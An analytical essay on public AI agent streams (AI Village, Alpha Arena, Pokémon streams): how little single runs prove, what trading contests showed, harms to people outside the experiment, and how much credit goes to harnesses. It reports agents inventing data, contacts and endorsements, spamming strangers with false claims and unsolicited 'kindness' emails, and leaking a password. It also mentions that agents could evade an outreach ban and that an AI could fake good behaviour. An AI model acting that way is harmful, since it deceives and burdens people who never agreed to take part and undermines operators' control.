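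A similar calculation applies to behaviour that nobody has seen. If it occurs at random, on average *r* times per hour, the chance of *n* hours without it is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. Not seeing it in *n* hours therefore rules out only rates above about 3/*n*. When Tekofsky wrote her review, GPT-5.2 had gone at most 220 hours (11 weeks of about 20 hours each) without being seen to invent a resource. That is compatible with an average of one invention every 73 hours, or about one every three and a half weeks.

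That figure assumes observers catch every case. If they catch only a fraction *d*, the limit rises to 3/(*dn*). The fraction depends on the behaviour, since observers are more likely to notice weeks spent on a spreadsheet than an invented detail. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent publish an iPhone app, and it gave Apple a made-up phone number. They checked on the agent every day but noticed the number only when they later reviewed the logs. They warn that the logs of a long task can reach hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and that even an automated search may miss something. If the Village's observers catch one invention in ten, GPT-5.2's clean record is compatible with an invention every 7 hours or so, or roughly every second working day.

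Ranking two models takes many more runs. Suppose one completes a task 60% of the time and the other 40%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't exist. The number of runs they need for each model is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94.1,

which rounds up to 95. The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two error rates, and the middle term measures how much the results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, a gap half as wide needs about four times as many runs.

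At the Village's June 2026 cost of almost $8 per agent-hour, running each of two models 95 times on a 20-hour goal would cost about $30,000. Some tasks cost far more. Anthropic spent about $20,000 to have Claude agents build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, so 190 such attempts would cost about $3.8 million.

A few runs are enough to show a very large gap between two models, because chance is a poor explanation when one almost always succeeds and the other almost always fails. Hershey's early Pokémon tests, in which the first model couldn't even start the game, are persuasive for this reason.

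### Why a long run is still one run

The Village produces hundreds of agent-hours a week, which can look like a large sample. But the 3/*n* rule assumes that the hours are independent, meaning that what happens in one hour doesn't help predict what happens in another. Hours in a stream usually aren't independent. When Claude spent about 80 hours stuck in Mt. Moon, anyone who saw it lost in the tenth hour could have guessed that it would still be there in the eleventh, so the 80 hours should be counted as one failure.

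Statisticians have a standard correction for this. If the correlation between any two hours of a run is *ρ*, then *n* hours provide about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a fairly weak correlation of 0.1, 80 hours count as about 9 independent hours, and a run of any length counts as fewer than 10. Nobody knows *ρ* for the Village's agents. Estimating it would require running several copies of the same model in the same harness, all starting with an empty memory.

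The hours of a stream are linked partly because small early differences grow. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at programming tasks, repeating each set-up ten times. Scores from a single pass through all 500 tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and ended in different strategies. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time.

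An average over 500 tasks hides most of this variation, but a viewer's impression of one long task is subject to all of it. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, gives an example in which a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run of a task and 0.10 on its third, while Gemini scored 0.10 on its first two runs and 0.70 on its third. A viewer who watched only one run of each model would have preferred Qwen after the first run but Gemini after the third.

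Memory can make the effects of such accidents last much longer. The agents that Bjarnason and colleagues studied started each attempt afresh and never had to summarise their history. In the Village, Gemini 3.1 made a note to avoid threads where agents on a social media site for AIs were repeating themselves. When it later compressed its memory, the note became a warning that the threads could cause "context collapse within the simulation". From then on, Gemini's prompt included a list of forbidden threads. Another copy might have summarised the note accurately, without introducing the warning. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of agents that browse the web, likewise finds that the success rate from a single run is an especially incomplete estimate when an agent's learned state changes along the way.

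This matters most for claims about what a model never does. Suppose some copies of a model decide within their first few weeks that their computer is hostile, and the rest never do. Once a copy has got through those weeks without deciding this, we learn almost nothing about the other copies by watching it for another thousand hours. Seeing one copy that never decides this rules out only the possibility that more than 95% of copies do.

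Adding more agents helps less than it seems to, because they talk to each other. All four agents in the Village came to believe in o3's invented contact list, but the belief had a single origin. Counting it as four separate cases would greatly exaggerate how readily models invent things.

### Alpha Arena

Alpha Arena, a live trading contest run by the AI company Nof1, had better controls than the Village. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, published during the first season, explains the design. In October 2025, six models received $10,000 each in real money to trade six cryptocurrencies. Every two to three minutes, each model received current prices, some statistics about them and the state of its own account, and replied with an order or a decision to hold. All six had the same instructions and no access to news. Their only record of past decisions was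 their open positions, so little memory could build up. Viewers could read the models' reasoning.

Even so, each model had only one 17-day run. The models could also borrow to make their bets up to 20 times larger, and at that level a 5% price move in the wrong direction wipes out the money behind a trade. Nof1 describes a Bitcoin purchase that Claude Sonnet 4.5 held for almost 16 hours, deciding 443 times in a row to keep it. Counting each decision separately would overstate the evidence, because they all concerned the same bet. Near the end of that trade, on 20 October, Claude's account was up 23%, slightly more than the eventual winner's final gain, but Claude went on to lose at least 30% of its money.

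The final figures come from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, which lists balances shared by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, and from Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese-language review of the contest.

| Model | Final balance (ForkLog) | Gain or loss from that balance | Gain or loss (Sina) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | +22% | +22% |
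| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | +5% | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% | −31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% | −57% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% | −45% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% | −63% |

The two accounts name the same winners but rank Gemini and Grok in opposite order. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* also reports a 63% loss for GPT-5, which supports Sina's figures.

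Nof1 warned during the season that "early successes may be the result of luck". Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, estimated how traders with no skill would have done by simulating random trades in the same coins with similar borrowing. Around 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek had each more than doubled their money. Ross found that random trading would match the leader's profit about 10% of the time. If that is the chance for one random trader, the chance that at least one of six does as well is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because traders in the same few coins tend to rise and fall together, but the leader's profit was still weak evidence of skill. By the end of the season, Ross could see no sign that any model had beaten random trading.

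A simulation can repeat the same trading days, which a live contest can't. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, replayed three periods of the US stock market, releasing each headline to the agents only after its original publication time. When two runs of the same model differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices, their returns differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. In the 2026 market, the best and worst of the six models were 8.7 points apart. If returns follow a bell curve, telling those two models apart would take about five runs of each, but telling apart typical neighbours in the ranking would take around 110 runs of each. The spread can be even wider in other set-ups. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) reports that the same model trading on identical data can have a Sharpe ratio, which is return relative to risk, anywhere from −1 to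 +2.

Nof1 ran a second contest, Season 1.5, from 20 November to 3 December 2025. Eight models traded mainly US technology stocks in four parallel competitions. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* reports a total stake of $320,000, or $10,000 for each model in each competition. One competition had no special conditions, one required defensive trading, one let the models see their rivals' results, and one encouraged heavy borrowing. Each model had four runs, but only one under each set of conditions, and all 32 accounts depended on the same few stocks in the same two weeks.

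According to a Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026), only six of the 32 accounts made a profit, and the models together lost about a third of the money. Grok 4.20 won, and Aigazine wrote that it had "proved it's the real deal in AI trading". The same article reports that Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek, which came first and second in the previous season, were each down about 40% shortly after the close. Nobody can say whether they were lucky in October, unlucky in November, or worse at trading stocks than cryptocurrencies. Season 2 had not started by late November 2026. Sina reports that Nof1 plans longer contests and comparisons with simple strategies such as buying and holding.

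Some of the models' habits were more consistent than their rankings. In Season 1 and the trial runs before it, Claude almost never bet on falling prices, Gemini often did, and Qwen made the largest bets. Azhang described the same three tendencies after Season 1.5, although the market and the instructions had changed. Ross suspects that such patterns come from each model's bias towards certain words rather than anything deeper, but an investor would want to know about them either way. Qwen's trading frequency was less consistent. According to Sina, it made only 43 trades in all of Season 1 but 1,418 in a single competition of Season 1.5.

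There is stronger evidence that current models are poor traders than there is for any ranking of them. ThinkAdvisor reports that the blog Flat Circle tracked 11 such contests and that the median model made a profit in only two. In Wang's 91 simulated runs, no model showed a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investing styles would explain.

### What a single case can prove

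Kapoor and colleagues reply to the sceptics that large samples are needed only to estimate average performance, and that one success is enough to show that an agent can do something. For early warning, the important question is whether an agent can do a task at all, because a task that it completes once with generous resources may soon be routine.

Their iPhone app is a good example, although they did not broadcast the run. The agent built a simple breathing-exercise app, wrote its privacy policy and submitted it to Apple, all in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, but only once because the agent made a mistake, losing track of its login details. The researchers told Apple about the run four weeks before publishing, so it could prepare for a large number of automated submissions.

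The experiment's single success is compatible with a true success rate of only 5%, but even that rate would be enough to worry Apple, because a spammer can make many cheap attempts and keep only the successes. Building and submitting the app cost about $25 in model use, and almost all the remaining cost went on checking whether Apple had replied. At a 5% success rate, a spammer would need an average of 20 attempts for each accepted app, which would cost about $500.

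The 5% floor depends on knowing how many attempts there were. If someone runs an agent 100 times and publishes the one success, the floor drops to 0.05%. Public streams have an advantage over a company's demonstration video here, because viewers see the failures too. But viewers don't see the private runs before launch, and both Anthropic and Nof1 made some. An existence proof also requires that the event happened and that the agent was responsible for it, which is a reason to check the screenshots and the record of human help.

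A single failed run, by contrast, is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability, because it rules out only success rates above 95%. But one case of harmful behaviour can be reason enough to act. The Village's operators told Claude agents to stop emailing strangers without needing to know how often the agents invent partnerships.

Tekofsky's finding that o3 habitually invented data is one of her best supported, because the team saw the same habit in a copy with a fresh memory. The general improvement during 2025 is also fairly well supported, since it appeared in several models and many goals, but the instructions changed and disruptive agents were retired, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the models. She also writes that Claude agents led on nearly every goal. This is better supported than a ranking of individual models because it draws on seven Claude models, but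 no one had defined "leading" in advance, and the agents influenced one another throughout.

The claim that Claude agents don't cheat is much weaker, because the Village blog mentions only three occasions when other models cheated. If those were the only real opportunities to cheat, and the Claude agents were honest each time, their record would still be compatible with a cheating rate of up to 63%.

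## Whether showing agents to the public does more good than harm

A stream can do harm or get people interested in AI whether or not it is accurate. Kokotajlo set out the case for streams in *My pitch for the AI Village*, which he posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025 to explain his $100,000 donation. He guessed that funders of AI safety should be giving the Village about $4 million a year, and several commenters argued with him.

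He isn't a neutral judge. He writes that the Village was largely his idea, which he suggested to Sage in August 2024, and AI Digest lists him as an adviser.

### Kokotajlo's case and the question of money

Kokotajlo expected that researchers would learn from the Village and that stories from it would repeatedly go viral. Many people think of AI as a tool that does nothing until someone uses it, and he thought watching agents pursue goals for months would change their minds. Tekofsky had told him that people with no interest in AI mostly said the Village made it feel real. Kokotajlo hoped this attention would lead to more evidence of how powerful and how poorly understood AI is, which would attract more attention, until people outside AI companies demanded a slower and more accountable approach. He added that anyone who expects AI progress to stall should want the evidence too, because it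 would prove them right.

One critic replied that $4 million would be 4% of all spending on AI alignment, which the critic thought far too much for a project whose benefit was so indirect. The critic preferred to fund campaigns to slow AI development, and suggested asking the campaigners how much they would pay for an entertaining demonstration of agents. Another commenter preferred benchmarks that test models for honesty and safety. Kokotajlo answered that such benchmarks can't distinguish an AI that behaves well from one that has memorised the rules and is faking. The objection is reasonable, but an agent could also fake good behaviour in the Village.

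The argument about the $4 million matters less now. Kokotajlo said that he would probably stop donating once the Village had $400,000 a year for computing, which he estimated would run four agents around the clock, or 672 agent-hours a week. By the summer of 2026 the Village had 27 agents running 40 hours a week, or 1,080 agent-hours, and in June its computing was costing about $120,000 a year. Staff cost more than computing. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, a funding application from 2025, requests $800,000 to run the whole organisation, including its other projects, for a year at its existing size. It is still fair to ask whether its staff would do more good elsewhere.

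The donors also disagreed about what they were paying for. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, had earlier given Sage $550,000 for AI Digest's public explainers and demonstrations. Joel Becker, who directed $71,700 to the project through the funding site Manifund, thought it should prioritize science over public communication. He called its effective sample size "tiny" and didn't know how far to trust the set-up, but saw great potential. If Becker is right, the logs could justify the cost even without a public audience.

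### Whether companies could train against it

Kokotajlo mainly worried that the Village would help AI companies build more powerful models faster. A company can improve a model on almost any test it can run cheaply and often, by adjusting the training, rerunning the test and keeping whatever raised the score. One commenter argued that capability tests do more harm than good unless their makers keep them from the companies. The same person expected the Village to inspire imitators with no interest in safety. Another brought up ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that gave researchers a common target in the early 2010s and helped start the neural network boom.

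Kokotajlo compared the Village with METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own. He wrote that the objection applies equally to METR, so people who approve of METR should approve of the Village. He expected to learn about as much from one as from the other. He also proposed a reversal test, asking whether, if it is harmful to reveal what agents can do, he should be trying to suppress that information or urging the companies to keep quiet about it.

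The comparison with METR persuades only people who already approve of METR. The commenter who mentioned ImageNet did not approve of it, and replied that other capability tests were part of the problem. The reversal test also has a gap, as the first commenter noted, because telling the public how capable agents are is different from giving companies an easy way to measure it repeatedly. Kokotajlo eventually called his position a "leap of faith" in humanity. He was betting that an informed public would do more good than faster AI development would do harm, and the exchange does not settle whether he was right.

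The objection is weaker against the Village than against most tests. Its changing goals, single runs and lack of an automatic score make it a poor training target as well as a poor measuring instrument. Even the commenter who worried about repeatable tests wasn't sure the Village was one, and was thinking more of the larger versions Kokotajlo imagined.

Claude Plays Pokémon is a better target, because anyone can restart the game and see how far the player gets. But Anthropic had already been running that test privately for months, so it didn't need the stream to learn where Claude failed, and its rivals may have learned more from the stream than it did.

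The Village's logs could also help developers. AI Digest forbids training on them without permission, but a developer who sees a hundred misclicks in the logs can still write new training tasks that involve clicking. The effect is probably small, since the large companies can watch their own agents fail at far more tasks than the Village's agents have attempted.

### What viewers take away

Several commenters doubted that viewers would draw the conclusions Kokotajlo wanted. One pointed out that most people see only a snapshot, so someone who watches Claude get lost in Google Docs may decide that agents are "crappy and therefore harmless" without asking how good they will be in a year. The same commenter thought that once agents worked well, companies would rush to demonstrate them and the Village would become redundant. Kokotajlo replied that the operators are doing it wrong if the agents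 only do what a company could show in a product demonstration. He wanted to see agents make difficult ethical and political decisions, forecast the future and examine their own values. This is a decent answer to the objection about redundancy, and companies also have little reason to broadcast weeks of failure.

The agents' charm was a concern from the start. Kokotajlo found them adorable himself and admitted that this would make some people happier to put AIs in charge. Months later, a reader who had enjoyed the Village wrote that it was "just too lovable". The reader argued that viewers end up rooting for the agents, and that the Village's goals were so innocent that it was unlikely to reveal serious dangers before agents caused them elsewhere. Kokotajlo replied that he had never meant the Village as a scary demonstration, and that if it led people to expect slower progress, perhaps they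 were right to expect it.

But he also said he was "quite worried" that the Village makes AI look weaker than it is. Its harness may not suit the models, the companies haven't trained them to use it, and the agents get in one another's way. If so, viewers who conclude that agents are weak are mistaken, and publicity spreads the mistake. His answers rebut this objection less effectively than any other in the replies.

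Some of the charm comes from how the operators tell the stories. AI Digest's *Research Robots*, about the agents' experiment on human subjects, begins its results section with "Yada yada yada, analysis, joke, witty reference". One reader of Kokotajlo's post asked the team to choose less cute goals and say more about cheating and other dark tendencies. A team member replied that the agents really had been cooperative and clumsy, so the team reported that. The later posts on fabricated emails and deception partly meet the request, though they are also full of jokes.

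There is very little evidence about what viewers learn. In June 2025 AI Digest reported about 15,000 mailing-list subscribers, 1.6 million Twitter impressions over the previous year, and a rise from about 800 to 3,800 Twitter followers in two and a half months. Most of these figures cover all of its work, and an impression may be someone scrolling past. TechCrunch had covered the Village, and a YouTube video that featured it had 48,000 views. The only evidence of use by policymakers is one event where congressional staff saw a video of the team demonstrating the Village. British civil servants use two other AI Digest pieces in their training materials, but not the Village. AI Digest says it can't easily measure its effect on policy professionals and collects anecdotes instead.

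Press coverage at least shows what some journalists took away. The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast for people who already follow AI, introduced the Village as one of the most compelling attempts to find out how agents behave together. In *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, written for the more general audience of the technology site Gizmodo, Tom Hawking called the episode a reminder that "we’re not quite on the verge of the singularity" and mocked the agents for having raised only $1,984. He mentioned that six more models had joined since April but didn't say whether they were more capable. One article can't show what the public thinks, but Hawking's reaction is the one that the commenter on snapshots had predicted.

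The agents' public following also seems small. Kokotajlo's post includes a story, labelled as fiction, about what success might look like, in which fans are donating six-figure sums a year by early 2026 to keep the agents running. In April 2026, an agent posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) announced that the Village's fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders had reached $65 from two donors, and later $115 from three. The fundraiser was for a different cause, but the forum's readers were about as sympathetic an audience as the agents were likely to find, and they voted both comments below zero.

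Nobody seems to have published a survey of viewers, although one would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show a recap of the Village to a random half of a group and an ordinary news article about AI to the other half, then ask everyone which of several tasks agents will be able to do in six months. After six months, they could check whether the recap had made people's expectations more accurate or merely higher or lower. They would need about 385 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of correct answers to a question. The survey would probably cost less than running the Village for a month.

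### People who never agreed to take part

The clearest harm from the Village so far has fallen on people who weren't watching it. The Claude agents attempted roughly 300 emails in the autumn of 2025, and the few dozen that reached charities and games journalists mostly contained false claims. The agents told the charities about an endorsement that Heifer had never given, and pitched the journalists a puzzle game they had made. Tekofsky found that most of the agents began these pitches accurately but started making things up after five or ten emails. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers already used the game in class, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organisations had adopted it, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent only seven emails, all truthful.

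Journalists can delete a bad pitch in seconds, so they lost little time. The false claims could have done more damage, because a charity might have adopted the agents' tool because of an endorsement that never happened. The agents also kept using Heifer's name as an endorsement after it had turned them down.

In December the operators asked ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as possible for a variety of people, and said an act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it (AI Digest, *Do random acts of kindness!*, 2025). The agents could hardly meet those terms without writing to people. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 thank-you emails on the first day and Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11. According to the machine-written summary on the same page, the count had reached 157 acts by Christmas Day, with one confirmed positive response, from the owner of a chair-caning business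 in Canada. Guido van Rossum, the creator of the programming language Python, replied "Stop," and the programmer Dan Abramov asked Opus to tell the whole Village that spamming people isn't kindness.

Opus also wrote to Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and UTF-8, the standard text encoding on the internet. Pike posted the email on the social network Bluesky with a message to the people behind it. He criticized the AI industry's spending and its effects on society, and objected that the industry had still found time to "have your vile machines thank me for striving for simpler software". He added, "I can’t remember the last time I was this angry."

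The programmer Simon Willison (2025) used the Village's public transcripts to work out what had happened in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. Opus found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. It filled in the recipient, subject and text over several short computer sessions, then confirmed that the number of sent emails had risen from 58 to 59. In the updates that Willison quotes, Opus carefully checks whether the email was sent but never addresses whether Pike would want it. It had already written to van Rossum and another well-known language designer that morning, and was considering emailing three more famous programmers.

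Willison found the Village interesting as a test of models, but he objected to letting agents send unsolicited email to strangers without human review. He thought Tekofsky's earlier post had missed this by concentrating on the errors. Even an accurate email would have taken up the time of someone who had nothing to do with the experiment. He also criticised signing the emails "Claude Opus 4.5", because some people blamed Anthropic, which had no part in running the Village.

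Binksmith replied that the agents had rarely emailed people until recently, so the team hadn't properly considered the problem. He accepted that the team should probably have changed the agents' instructions during the poverty goal, when the agents first wrote to organisations. However, Tekofsky had published her account of the earlier emails five weeks before Christmas. Binksmith also thought that the emails had wasted very little time, and he is probably right. Even if all 157 acts were emails and each took two minutes to read, that is only about five hours, but Pike and Willison weren't complaining about lost time.

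Broadcasting didn't cause these harms, since agents in a private experiment with the same goal and internet access would have sent Pike the same email. He would also have had more trouble finding out why, whereas the public transcripts let Willison explain the episode within a day. But publicity does add a privacy risk. The files Willison downloaded evidently included Pike's full email address, since he had to black it out himself. According to a notice under the agents' emails, conversations with them are published by default, so the reply of someone who writes back to complain may be published too.

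The danger of leaks was already clear in 2025, when Gemini tweeted its own Twitter password and Twitter banned it. A member of the team mentioned this in the replies to Kokotajlo, while explaining that the agents had no bank accounts because they might reveal the details on the stream or in their memories. The password leak seems to have harmed only the operators, but an agent that held a stranger's secrets could do more damage by leaking them.

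The people who took part in the agents' research study had at least chosen to answer a survey, and the operators stepped in before the agents could mislead them about payment and ethics approval. GPT-5 wrote the worst draft, which promised both payment and an ethics board, but according to *Research Robots* it never showed that draft to anyone. The 39 people who answered the other survey spent their time on a study that couldn't have answered its research question, which is a smaller harm than being misled. AI VTubers can harm people in a different way, by saying something offensive to a live audience.

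### What the outreach rule removes

On 26 December 2025 Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't written to them first. About half an hour later he also banned comments and code contributions on GitHub, which some agents had started preparing instead of emails. By June 2026 the operators had replaced the ban with the approval system Binksmith describes. They let an agent contact a stranger only if they expected the message to be of substantial value to that person.

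The rule directly addresses Willison's main complaint, because a human now decides whether an agent may approach a stranger. But it works only if the agents obey. When the operators refuse a request, they tell the agent not to go ahead, but it still has a computer and an internet connection. Willison first thought the operators should take away the agents' email accounts, then realised that an agent could open a free account elsewhere. The operators could make the rule secure only by cutting the agents off from the open internet, which would end most of what the Village does.

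The rule also makes the Village less realistic. Kokotajlo had recommended the Village partly because agents could recruit people to help them, as they can in ordinary use but not in most benchmarks. Viewers now see only the attempts that a human considered worthwhile, so they can't see how strangers would respond to the others, or whether an agent that nobody stops would learn from a complaint.

The rule against cold contact may also have affected the agents' results. Kozobarich reports that it made outreach harder during the 2026 fundraiser, when the agents also hesitated to open social media accounts and spent much of their effort proving that the donation links were genuine. The operators attributed that year's lower total to fading curiosity, but the 2025 agents had been free to write to anyone. Some of the GPT-5.6 agents have since become more reluctant to contact people than the rule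 requires, so it has stopped some welcome messages as well as spam.

Researchers could recover much of the lost evidence from the agents' requests to contact people, which record the intended recipient and message even when the email was never sent. If AI Digest published the share of requests it refuses for each model, with examples, researchers could compare the models' judgement about other people's time without bothering anyone. The models might look somewhat better than they are, since an agent may write more carefully when it knows a human will read its draft.

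## How much of a result belongs to the model and how much to the harness

The Village's approval rule is one way the people around an agent shape what viewers see it do. The harness shapes this on every turn, so when an agent finishes a game, the credit could belong to the model, the harness or both. The Pokémon streams are the best evidence for separating the two, because several operators have run different models through nearly the same game with different harnesses.

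In 2017 PokeBotBad, a hand-written speedrunning program with no AI model, finished the game in 1 hour 48 minutes. By contrast, *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (Bradshaw, 2025) reports that models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had trouble leaving the first room when they lacked a refined harness.

### What a Pokémon harness supplies

A person playing Pokémon has to read the screen, remember where they have been, choose a route and press buttons. A harness can do part or all of any of these jobs. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) compared the harnesses of the three best-known streams as they were when each stream became popular.

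| Stream | What the model receives with each picture | Tools | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Plays Pokémon | Location, which squares it can walk on, state of its team | Route-finder, knowledge base | Summaries in files |
| GPT Plays Pokémon | Location, state of its team, money, colours of squares | Buttons, a minimap it builds itself | Goal tracker, notepad |
| Gemini Plays Pokémon | Positions of objects, type of each square, which squares it can walk on | Route-finding helper, code, tools it writes itself | Notepad, map markers, a mental map |

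The facts in the second column come largely from the game's memory, so the model has much less to work out from the screen. In early 2025, models were very bad at reading the game's pixel art. A friend of Bradshaw's tried three models on *Pokémon Red* and wrote about it anonymously in *Research Notes* (2025). The friend had to colour every impassable square red and every passable one cyan, and the models still sometimes tried to walk through the red ones. The models also received the name of their current town as text. Without it, they guessed where they were and sometimes concluded that they had teleported across the map.

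Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a test in which the developer of Gemini Plays Pokémon removed all the images for part of the game and left only the text. Gemini played about as well as before, so its progress provides evidence about planning and persistence but almost none about vision.

A minimap helps with memory as well as sight, because it fills in as the player explores. A model prompted to explore everything first soon has a text map of the area to plan with. Route-finding tools help even more. Claude's tool walks to any reachable square on the screen, so Claude must still work out how to get around an obstacle bigger than the screen. Gemini could request a route halfway across a map if it had already visited the squares along the way.

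It is hard to say how much of the credit for Gemini's routes belongs to the model and how much to the harness. A second copy of Gemini found the routes, following instructions to carry out a breadth-first search in its reasoning. This standard method checks every square one step away, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the target. The developer chose the method, but Gemini had to carry it out, and it sometimes produced correct routes of up to 150 moves. According to The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokemon Blue*, another copy specialised in boulder-pushing puzzles.

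More help doesn't always produce better play. *Research Notes* reports that giving the models permanent labels for doors and buildings helped a little, but one wrong label could distract a model for hundreds of actions. Letting them draw their own maps in text probably did more harm than good. Highlighting the squares Claude had already visited made little difference until the prompt recommended a "depth-first search", which means following one path to its end before trying the next. Claude then searched a forest maze quite sensibly, though it gave up just short of the exit. Karten and colleagues likewise found that access to a Pokémon wiki sometimes made their agent worse, because it applied advice meant for a different version of the game.

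### From Claude 3 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5

After unsuccessful attempts by Claude 3 Sonnet and 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made real progress in *Red* but lost days in Mt. Moon. *Research Notes* gives 69 hours for the first crossing, while Kapoor and colleagues report 80, so the two sources may be describing different attempts. By late April 2025, Claude had gotten lost in the cave, dug its way back to the entrance and started again more than 100 times.

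Joel Zhang, a developer with no connection to Google, began streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro on *Pokémon Blue*, which is almost the same game as *Red*, on 28 March 2025. Gemini finished the game on 2 May, after 813 hours, but Zhang was still building the harness during that run. On 22 May he started a second run in which he kept the harness unchanged, and Gemini finished in 406.5 hours.

In the *Research Notes* tests, OpenAI's o3 once walked straight to the stairs out of the first room, which the other two models never managed. It then spent hundreds of actions trying to pick up a Poké Ball at a spot two squares away from the actual balls. Karten and colleagues report that GPT-5 completed *Red* in 6,470 steps in August 2025. According to a TechRadar headline they cite, GPT-5 took half as long as OpenAI's previous model, evidently o3, so o3 must have finished the game too. By December, GPT-5.1 had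 completed the longer *Pokémon Crystal*.

The next four Claude models after 3.7 Sonnet reached the same point in the story faster but got no further, according to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokemon* (2025), which a regular viewer wrote and Bradshaw edited. Claude Opus 4.5 got past it. It crossed Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps, or roughly six hours at its average pace, but then spent about 50,000 steps in one office building because it treated objects on the floor as worthless, and the key it needed was one of them. A mansion later in the game took another 112,000 steps. By February 2026, according to *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up*, it had won all eight badges and was stuck in Victory Road, the last cave, after 230,000 steps.

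Claude Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps but then stayed there for months. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026, a year after Gemini and nearly 15 months after Anthropic started the stream.

| Date | Model and game | Result | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *Red* | Stuck after about 215,000 actions | Marked-up screenshots, on-screen route-finder, critic |
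| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Blue* | Finished: 106,505 steps, 813 hours | Text map and helpers, changed during the run |
| Begun May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Blue* | Finished: 406.5 hours | Final version of the same harness, fixed |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, *Red* | Finished: 6,470 steps | Self-built minimap, goal tracker |
| By December 2025 | GPT-5.1, *Crystal* | Finished: 9,454 steps, 108 hours | Fairly minimal, with a minimap |
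| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, *Red* | Eight badges, stuck after 230,000 steps | Simple, with small changes since 2025 |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, *Red* | Stuck in Victory Road, reached in about 30,000 steps | Much the same |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, *Red* | Finished | Adds zoom, stored screenshots, longer button sequences |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, *FireRed* | Finished | Screenshots only |

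The step counts in this table are not comparable because, as Karten and colleagues point out, the streams have no shared definition of "steps", "actions" and "turns". A model that sends ten button presses at a time will have about a tenth as many steps as one that sends them singly. Hours are not comparable either, because the streams pause the game while waiting for the model's next input, so a slow model takes longer even if it plays the same moves.

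*SpeedrunBench* (2026) avoids both problems by counting frames, the pictures the game draws. Claude Opus 5 reached the first badge of *Blue* in 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol in 283,474 and Grok 4.6 in 477,140. At the Game Boy's rate of about 60 frames a second, that is roughly 45 minutes of play for Opus 5 and over two hours for Grok 4.6. The human record is about 11 minutes. All three models would have scored the same on a test that recorded only whether they got the badge.

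### Why Claude finally won

Hershey changed the harness for Claude Opus 4.7 so that the model could zoom in on parts of the screen, save screenshots for later and send longer sequences of button presses. One reader of *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026), which describes the run, asked whether the older models would do better in the new harness, but nobody has tested this.

The post gives the model most of the credit. In Victory Road the player must push boulders onto switches in the floor, and the post's author thinks that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 couldn't see the switches. Opus 4.7 could see them without zooming in, so it hardly needed the tool apparently designed for the purpose. Hershey had also removed some of the harness's help over the previous year, including a second copy of Claude that used to criticise the first.

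Viewers who had followed the stream closely raised good objections in the comments. One insisted that Opus 4.6 had seen the switches and described one in its notes, but usually dismissed them as decoration and later deleted the note. If so, the improvement was more in reasoning or memory than in vision. Another thought the longer button sequences mattered more than the zoom, because they let Claude escape from random battles without filling its context window. Opus 4.7 was also lucky to have thrown away the item that teaches a Pokémon to dig, because earlier Claude models had often undone their progress by digging out of a cave when they got frustrated.

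The model probably deserves most of the credit, because even without the new zoom it could handle the obstacle that had stopped two of its predecessors. Anthropic could get a much firmer answer with fairly little computation by saving the game at the entrance to Victory Road and running both models from there, with and without the new tools, ten times for each combination. The 40 attempts would skip everything before that point.

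### A victory from screenshots alone

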